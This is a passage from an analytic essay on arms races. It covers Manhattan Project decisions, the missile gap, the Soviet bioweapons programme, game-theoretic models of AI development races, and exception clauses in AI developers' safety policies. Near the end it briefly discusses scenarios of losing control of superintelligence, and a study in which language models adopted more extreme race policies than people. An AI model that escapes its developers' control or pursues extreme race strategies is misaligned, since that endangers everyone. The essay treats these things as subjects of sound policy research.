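These explanations can all be partly true, and the evidence is too thin to rank them with confidence. The table has only ten rows, several of which involve the same governments, and the memory of gas in the first war influenced decisions in the second. The sample also isn't random, because historians study limits that broke dramatically or held surprisingly, and gas is included because it held. Some entries are judgements, particularly those on what leaders feared, and changing one or two could make a different explanation look best. Even so, the table gives little support to the idea that fear for survival determines whether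 a limit holds. Leaders had that fear in three of the ten cases, and the limit held in two of them, though Britain's limit on gas in 1940 held only because the Germans never landed.

| Limit | Did leaders think survival was at stake? | Was a violation easy to see? | Was retaliation likely? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas: Germany, 1915 | Not immediately | Yes | Yes, after a delay | Broken |
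| Submarine rules: Germany, 1939 | No | Yes, though Germany denied sinking the *Athenia* | Yes | Broken, first against orders |
| Bombing of cities: Britain, 1940–42 | Yes in 1940, less so by 1942 | Yes | Yes | Broken in stages |
| Submarine rules: United States, 1941 | No | Yes, though the order was secret | Japan was already attacking merchant ships | Broken |
| Gas: Japan in China | No | Partly | No | Broken |
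| Bombing of cities: United States in Japan, 1945 | No | Yes | No | Broken |
| Gas: Britain, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held, but the invasion never came |
| Gas: Britain, 1944 | No | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Gas: Germany, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Gas: United States against Japan, 1945 | No | Yes | Not on a large scale | Held |

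## Were past beliefs in a decisive arms race correct?

Three large weapons programmes of the twentieth century grew partly out of beliefs that a rival was about to win an arms race: the American atomic bomb, the American missile build-up around 1960, and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons. Each belief turned out to be badly wrong, though it wasn't always foolish to hold it. Leaders can usually tell roughly who is winning a war, because armies advance or retreat in plain view. In an arms race, each side hides its work, so the belief that a rival is about to win may rest on a few hints and a good deal of fear.

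### The race against a German bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb began with good evidence. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms could split and release energy. By the end of April 1939 Germany had a secret nuclear project in its war office, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Physicists who had left Europe for America, such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, knew how good their German colleagues were, and many people thought Germany might be two years ahead. The Germans were also collecting heavy water, and according to *The New York Review of Books*, the only use anyone could think of for it was to start a chain reaction in uranium.

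Unless they had positive knowledge to the contrary, the Americans assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with all of German industry behind them, as Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) explains. That was a sensible precaution against Hitler, but it meant that a lack of evidence for a German bomb programme could never count against the belief. The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme. The American effort grew rapidly from about the same time. Ord calculates that the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

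Secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, was so secret that military intelligence officers knew nothing about atomic energy and could not have interpreted German research if they had found it. The army's chief of staff did not suggest until the autumn of 1943 that the project run its own intelligence mission, later known as Alsos. Its scientists followed the Allied armies through Italy and France, questioning physicists. Two Italian physicists thought a German bomb would take at least ten years.

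In November 1944 the Alsos team reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading scientists at the university. The scientists wouldn't talk, but HistoryNet reports that Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who was the team's scientific leader, found a large collection of their papers. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes his conclusion that Germany "had no atom bomb and was not likely to have one" soon. The first American test came eight months later.

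General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, seems to have accepted this by early December. In a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, his biographer Stan Norris says Groves tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working. Groves did not tell his superiors that the possibility had definitely ended until the following spring, when Alsos found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore in a German salt mine.

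By then Alsos had a second purpose, to keep German scientists and materials away from the Soviet Union, which the project had begun to treat as a rival before it had formally finished with Germany. On 15 March 1945, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a plant north of Berlin because it lay in the planned Soviet zone and American troops could not get there first.

The Germans had also misjudged the race. In August 1945, ten of their scientists, interned in a bugged English country house, heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. One of them, Werner Heisenberg, suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities, according to the transcripts in Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013).

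### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, to deter Hitler from using one. He soon saw how much effort the bomb demanded even of the United States and doubted that Germany could manage it. But he told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

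In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat first published this account of his departure in 1985. He adds that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the British also pushed him out, because a dispute with the Americans had made it awkward to have foreigners in their delegation. Rotblat's wife was also trapped in Poland. These facts complicate his motives for leaving, but they don't undermine his account of why he had joined.

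In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat says that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. Among those with scruples, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat's own departure had little chance of influencing them, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The chief had produced a file accusing him of spying, and imposed the ban even after admitting that the file was worthless.

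The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, recalled other pressures in the American Institute of Physics' *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1960). Washington always wanted the bomb as quickly as possible, and he was anxious to test it before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. He and his colleagues had also replaced one unchecked belief about an enemy with another. He said they had been "prisoners of the view" that Japan would not surrender without an invasion or something like it. They did not know that Japan had tried to negotiate through the Soviet government.

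The most organised attempt to reconsider came from the project's Chicago laboratory. On 11 June 1945 a committee led by the physicist James Franck sent the government a secret report, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The committee wrote that fear of Germany had been the main reason for building the bomb so fast. It proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island, which it thought would create the best conditions for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. It warned that without an effective agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the United States first showed that it had the weapon.

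Franck and colleagues also argued that if such a race was unavoidable, the United States would gain by keeping quiet for a few years. It was ahead and would soon be able to make bombs in quantity, while other countries would have to work from guesswork. The group estimated that rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

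Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that the Secretary of War was away. A panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer then rejected the proposal, concluding that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

On 17 July, the day after the first atomic bomb test, Szilard (1945) wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* that Germany's defeat had averted the danger of an atomic attack on America. He and 69 colleagues asked Truman to publish the terms Japan would face and give it a chance to surrender before he considered using the bomb. They did not ask for an absolute ban. Szilard could not get the petition to Truman or the Secretary of War before the bombing of Hiroshima.

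Szilard had helped to start the American programme in 1939. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that by the time of Szilard's petition, the project had changed from building a deterrent to building a weapon for striking first, while Szilard's own views had not changed. That seems right, and it helps to explain why better information did not restrain anybody in charge. The news from Strasbourg removed the original reason for the bomb, but the project's leaders had never agreed to stop if that reason disappeared.

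### Could a bomb set the atmosphere on fire?

The Manhattan Project also produced the closest precedent for a safety limit in a race that its participants thought was existential. In 1942 a few physicists met in Berkeley to discuss bomb design, and Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the bomb's heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too. The reaction could then spread around the planet.

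Oppenheimer was alarmed and told Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he had thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed that a bomb must not be built unless the calculations showed firmly that it could not explode the air or the sea.

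This was a unilateral limit, since it did not depend on whether Germany would take the same care. A Nazi victory is Walzer's clearest example of a danger grave enough to justify breaking a limit, yet Compton thought even that preferable to risking everybody's life. His reasoning is hard to fault, because a burning atmosphere would have killed everyone the bomb was supposed to protect.

Hans Bethe, an authority on nuclear fusion, studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and quickly found that it was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview published by Horgan (2015) in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski later did more detailed calculations at Los Alamos. He, Edward Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, dated August 1946.

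The three men compared how fast fusion supplies energy with how fast radiation removes it, because a fire can spread only if fusion is faster. Fusion heats the nitrogen nuclei, which pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons radiate it away. Whenever the men were unsure of a quantity, they chose the more dangerous value, and the losses were still greater than the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at a little over a hundred billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

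No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. By the report's figures, heating a ball of air over fifty metres in radius would have taken more than a million kilograms of bomb material, burning perfectly. The first test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Light would also carry off energy by bouncing off the electrons, an effect that Compton himself had discovered. Konopinski and his colleagues called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they wanted more work because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

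The famous figure of three in a million comes from Buck's 1959 article. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project go ahead only if the calculated risk was below that level. There are good reasons to doubt that anyone applied such a limit. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that Compton had never seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations.

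LA-602 calculates a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which isn't a probability either. Somebody would have had to judge separately how likely the physics was to be wrong, and it is difficult to see how anyone could have put that chance as low as three in a million. Oppenheimer recalled that the best guesses of the first bomb's power were "really quite far off". He remembered Bethe's as about 5,000 tons of TNT, and the explosion was equivalent to about 20,000. An error of that size could not have endangered the atmosphere. But a careful calculation can also leave out a nuclear reaction. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times its expected power because its designers had overlooked one.

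Even a true risk of three in a million would not have been negligible. With about 2.3 billion people alive, it would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

Restricted Data says it is hard to know how seriously the scientists took the danger. Bethe wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the concern was "very well taken" (Bethe, 1946), but in 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense". He may have meant that it was a reasonable question with a clear answer. Compton probably did believe that the project should stop unless it could rule out the danger, since he wrote so himself, though more than a decade later. The numerical limit is much more doubtful.

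Compton's condition also never required him to give anything up. A few theorists spent some time on the problem, and their answer allowed the project to continue. If the safety margin had been uncomfortably thin, the same small group would have had to decide in secret whether to stop and, as they saw it, give Hitler the lead.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Max Tegmark urged AI companies to make a calculation like Compton's before releasing extremely powerful systems. He put the chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 per cent (quoted in Freethought Blogs, *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI*, 2025). A developer could promise to stop if the risk exceeded a stated level, but it would be much harder to agree on how large the risk is. Bethe could work from known physics, while nobody has comparable equations for the behaviour of advanced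 AI.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and two months later it used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. In their National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, a joint assessment for the president, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. These were estimates of what Soviet factories could make, but many politicians and journalists treated them as forecasts.

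By August 1960 the agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have ready by mid-1961. The Air Force expected about 200, the CIA about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50. The Air Force wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for funds. The evidence was thin enough for each service to believe the estimate that suited it, so the disagreement doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest.

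American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding the expected launch sites, but they had not covered the whole country. The flights stopped after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. That August an American satellite returned its first usable film. In September 1961, with much better coverage, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the Soviet Union had four at its operational base. The United States already had several times as many missiles.

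Several people and institutions benefited from the mistaken belief in a missile gap. John F. Kennedy used it against the Republicans in the 1960 election, and the Air Force and its contractors used it to argue for larger budgets. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged it by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which made his country look stronger than it was. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, but he couldn't give the public the best evidence against it without revealing the secret reconnaissance flights.

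Correcting the mistake did not stop the build-up. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and in October his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described America's superiority. The administration went on to build a force of 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles and 656 submarine-based Polaris missiles. McNamara admitted in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, though he maintained that it had been right to insure against the worst.

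The satellites eventually helped to restrain both sides. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments could agree to limit their missile launchers partly because each could count the other's from space. Observers can measure only part of the gap between American and Chinese AI, because companies can test one another's released models but not their unreleased ones.

Intelligence agencies sometimes underestimate a rival's progress. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for it. American analysts also underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the later 1960s. Famous false alarms show that sincere fear is poor evidence of a real emergency, as critics of Walzer's exemption argue, but they don't show how often such fears are justified.

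### The Soviet biological programme

In November 1969 President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling these weapons but gave them no way to inspect one another.

The Soviet Union then expanded its own programme. In 1973 its leaders set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines, to develop weapons using the new methods of genetic engineering. At its height in the 1980s the whole programme employed about 60,000 people, according to Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated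 meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible.

In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek attributes the programme partly to his and his colleagues' belief that Nixon's announcement was a trick and that the Americans had merely hidden their work better. They were themselves hiding a weapons programme behind a civilian organisation, which must have made this easier to believe.

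American intelligence may have encouraged the Soviet belief that the United States still had a secret biological programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to tell the Soviets that such a programme existed. If so, part of the American government was telling Moscow that the United States was breaking a ban that other American officials were still negotiating. But the evidence does not show how much the false reports influenced Soviet leaders. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the Soviet programme in 2012, lacked most of the records of the leadership's decisions.

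Other explanations are also plausible. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and ambitious scientists wanted money to catch up with the West in genetics. If Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were cheating, they could have complained to the United Nations Security Council or withdrawn from the treaty on three months' notice. They did neither, which suggests that they wanted both the weapons and the treaty, and that the supposed American programme served at least partly as a justification for people like Alibek.

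Western governments, by contrast, underestimated the Soviet programme. They had suspicions, particularly after Sverdlovsk, but did not grasp its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States then privately pressed Moscow about it, and the two sides agreed to visit some of each other's sites.

In December 1991 Alibek toured American facilities, including the former weapons centre at Fort Detrick, and found no weapons programme. He writes that officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation to report evidence of one. He resigned soon afterwards and moved to the United States. As with Rotblat, learning the truth about the rival changed what Alibek was willing to do, but it did not have the same effect on his superiors.

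Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive biological work in 1992, after the collapse of the Soviet Union had cut much of its funding. Correcting the Soviet belief about the arms race may have helped, but political change and exposure by defectors probably mattered more. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. In recent years the US State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

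## What do models of a race predict about safety?

A mistaken fear of a rival can do as much harm as a justified one, because people act on what they believe. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study how such fears affect safety. The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

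### A simple race

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. After that, only the winner's safety level matters. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

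A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins. At enmity 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, which is the most extreme form of the belief that a race is existential. Arthur Compton thought Nazi slavery was better than the end of humanity, which would put his enmity a little below 1.

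In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to the AI research of their day, when groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams know only that each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose all n teams choose safety s and have enmity e, and one considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

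1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Its own victory is worth s on average and a rival's is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The team therefore gains εse/μ.
3. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less safe. That costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n. Rearranging gives the formula in the paper:

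s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

If μ is 1, two teams with enmity 0.5 choose full safety, so there is no risk of disaster. If their enmity is 1 instead, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams at enmity 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Believing that a race is existential doesn't produce these dangers by itself. If μ is 2, two teams with enmity 1 choose full safety, because they would gain too little by cutting corners. The percentages also depend on the assumptions that each added unit of safety slows a team by the same amount and that only one team can win. Nobody knows the value of μ for AI, so the model is a better guide to what raises the risk than to how large the risk is.

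### Why knowing more can be dangerous

A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, since it would rarely win otherwise. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut safety too to stay ahead, and so do the teams above them.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the danger depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, and the enmity between teams is e. The second team can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. This is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which is what the second team gets if the leader wins. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to Δ/e so that the second team has no reason to overtake. With enmity 1 and a lead of 0.2, even the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

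The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. When teams that already know their own capabilities also learn their rivals', the risk falls at enmity 0.5 but can rise at enmity 1. For example, with two teams, enmity 1 and μ at 2, it rises from 33% to 42%.

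*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the highest score no longer always wins. It calls a race decisive if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can settle the result. When luck matters more, making capabilities public is safer than letting each state know only its own, because weak states learn they are far behind and compete less. Disclosure increases the danger only in highly decisive races, where close rivals learn how close they are.

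Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly revealing its real strength. That seems optimistic, since the United States kept building missiles after it learnt the truth.

A common argument for racing, that a big lead would leave time for safety, may hold only when the rivalry is mild. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But when enmity is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the work.

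### When a sincere promise stops paying

A team might try to escape the race by promising full safety. *Racing to the Precipice* does not consider promises, but the effect of one can be worked out from its rules. If two teams have enmity 1, μ is 1 and neither team has any knowledge of capabilities, each cares only about its chance of winning safely. In equilibrium that chance is 25%, because each team wins half the time and half of all victories end in disaster.

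If the first team promises full safety and the second is certain that it will keep its word, the second team no longer needs to cut so many corners, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The first team wins less often than before, but every win is safe, so its chance of a safe victory rises from 25% to 33%. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. Even a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster can therefore gain by committing to full safety, provided that its rival believes the promise.

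Once the second team has settled on 0.82, the first team's best move is to break its promise and drop to about 0.70, which raises its chance of a safe victory to 43%. The first team made the promise sincerely and has learnt nothing new since, but keeping it is no longer in the team's interest. Economists call this time inconsistency. A government that promises never to pay ransoms has the same problem, because the promise deters kidnappers but becomes painful to keep once somebody has taken a hostage. A rival who expects this won't believe the promise, and both teams return to a safety level of 0.5.

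A mutual promise of full safety helps only partly. If both teams keep it, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory, twice its chance when they race. But either team can raise its own chance to 54% by secretly lowering its safety level to 0.82, which cuts the other's chance to 33%.

A lone promise is much less attractive when there are more rivals. If one of five teams committed to full safety, the other four would keep racing one another, and the committed team's chance of winning safely would fall from 4% to about 0.02%. AI is probably closer to this five-team case, since there are several frontier developers in America and more in China. A developer with that many rivals has a strong reason to prefer conditional commitments, even if it sincerely wants safety.

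Keeping a promise can also stop being in a team's interest because circumstances change. Two teams that make their promises at enmity 0.5 give up nothing, because they would choose full safety anyway. If they later see the race as existential, keeping the same promises requires a large sacrifice. Races may also become more decisive as they go on, which would make a promise of caution harder to keep. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that American physicists published important results on nuclear fission until about 1940, when they began to keep such results secret because a bomb had started to look achievable.

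A promise can hold without outside enforcement only if keeping it remains the promiser's best choice at every later date. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, look for agreements that meet this standard. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of that research. The disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms can keep to a safe pace if each knows the other will respond to any cheating by racing forever.

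The threat of a race keeps firms at a safe pace only if the technology is dangerous enough. When the danger is low, each firm prefers to race whatever the other does. When it is moderate, both racing and keeping to a safe pace can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make it race, although both firms would do better if they slowed down together. When the danger is high, the safe pace remains stable, but endless racing by both firms does not.

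Secrecy makes cheating more tempting. If firms can see each other's models only after release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, the agreement then holds only if firms release their models soon enough after developing them.

### Does the fear of losing favour cooperation?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions usually used to justify racing also give states reasons not to race. It accepts for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, would gain a decisive military advantage, and it assumes that states act rationally to survive. A nuclear-armed rival would then see the project as a mortal threat and might attack its data centres before it was finished. If the builders lost control of an AI that could defeat any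 army, they would be in mortal danger themselves. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy.

Winning alone is therefore worth little, which makes the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their argument only works with the values in this order.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

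The main question is whether racing alone is worth so much less than holding back together. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams with enmity 1 face a prisoner's dilemma, since a team that cheats gets 54% instead of 50%. That model leaves out wars and coups, so Katzke and Futerman could fairly argue that it overstates the value of winning. But their own numbers are only illustrative, and leaders who expect to avoid those dangers would believe they were in a different game.

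Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state that cares only about survival would race. In their example, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Good inspections could reverse this decision by lowering the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%. Katzke and Futerman rely on checks like these more than on promises. They call a public statement a relatively weak commitment, and doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

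Monitoring works better when rivals already trust each other a little. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If that delay is too long, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Each firm may also fear that its rival is a type that will never stop, and if that fear is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster monitoring makes it safer to stop first, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, improving monitoring can therefore break an agreement to stop together before the monitoring is good enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

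In one of the paper's examples, the more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the easier it is to sustain a stop, because an endless race becomes less attractive. This seems to contradict the finding that enmity is dangerous, but the firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models want profits, and profits are all they lose when a rival makes progress. Neither model includes a firm that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so the models' encouraging results may not apply to an existential race.

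*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, the winner's advantage is so large that waiting has no value, and the players deploy "as if the risk were not there", however large the shared catastrophe. Greater danger makes firms more careful in Fudenberg and Koh's models but not in this one, largely because the models make different assumptions about what the loser has left.

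### What people do in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. The games were played between September 2020 and July 2024, took almost 200 hours in total, and each had four or more main actors. A race usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and usually needed government intervention, and deception was common even after the players had agreed. Losing states often used military force to stop the winner deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

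These findings come from the three senior facilitators' recollections, not from a count of what happened in each game. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so its design may encourage the dramatic endings the facilitators remember. Players also know that nobody will die if they take risks.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a more controlled test with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and players did not know when it would end.

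The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In further analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also report that falling behind encouraged unsafe choices, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In their fullest analyses, the basic effect of a player's position was barely significant when they accounted for first-round choices and not significant otherwise.

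Language models do not seem to be good substitutes for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models adopted more extreme policies than people in a similar game. It also warns that a model may not understand the task even if its overall results resemble people's.

The human experiment supports the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking. But it didn't test the central fear about AI, that a careless developer could endanger everyone, because players who took risks endangered only their own prize. Players might be more careful if they could ruin their opponents too, or they might take more risks because an opponent could ruin them anyway.

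## What exceptions do developers' safety policies contain?

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people took more risks after their opponents had done so. A developer can announce in advance that it might do the same by including an exception clause in its safety policy that says when it may loosen its limits. The easier the clause is to use, the less the policy binds the developer. Anthropic's exceptions became much easier to use between 2023 and 2026.

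### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such AI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

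Under the promise in OpenAI's Charter, a careful rival's progress is a reason for OpenAI to slow down. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with almost no enmity towards a careful rival would act the same way. The Charter makes no such promise about a careless rival, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success. By the end of 2025 it had not invoked the promise for anyone, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind had models of similar ability and published safety policies. OpenAI also left the promise out of its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it applies to its models, so there was no procedure for carrying it out.

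### Anthropic's emergency clause of 2023

Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and matched each level to a set of safeguards. It promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to train stronger models before it could provide the safeguards they required. This promise did not depend on which developer was ahead. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and called its main requirements for the next level, ASL-3, "difficult, binding constraints".

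The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as computing power. It set the tests to give warning with roughly a sixfold margin before the real danger. If a model turned out to have passed the next level already, staff would lock down its weights and executives would decide whether to delete them.

In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the marginal-risk argument, which holds that one developer's model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. The company might relax its safeguards if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but not if other companies' language models were the reason. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

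Anthropic allowed an exception for "a situation of extreme emergency", in which it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially. Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely unless it was stopped. AI would also have to be useful for stopping it. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

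This exception is close to Walzer's supreme emergency. Both involve a grave and imminent danger and some reason to think that loosening the limit would help. The consultation and the public case also resemble Orend's requirements that leaders appeal for help and declare what they intend. But Anthropic did not promise to try less harmful options first or say when the restrictions would return, and the words "such as" allow other kinds of emergency.

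The danger in Anthropic's example comes from the rogue state's recklessness. The example would not cover a hostile government that developed AI carefully, even if it was about to overtake everyone else. So the fear Amodei expressed in November 2026, that authoritarian states might build AI first, would not obviously have been enough to loosen the 2023 limits.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

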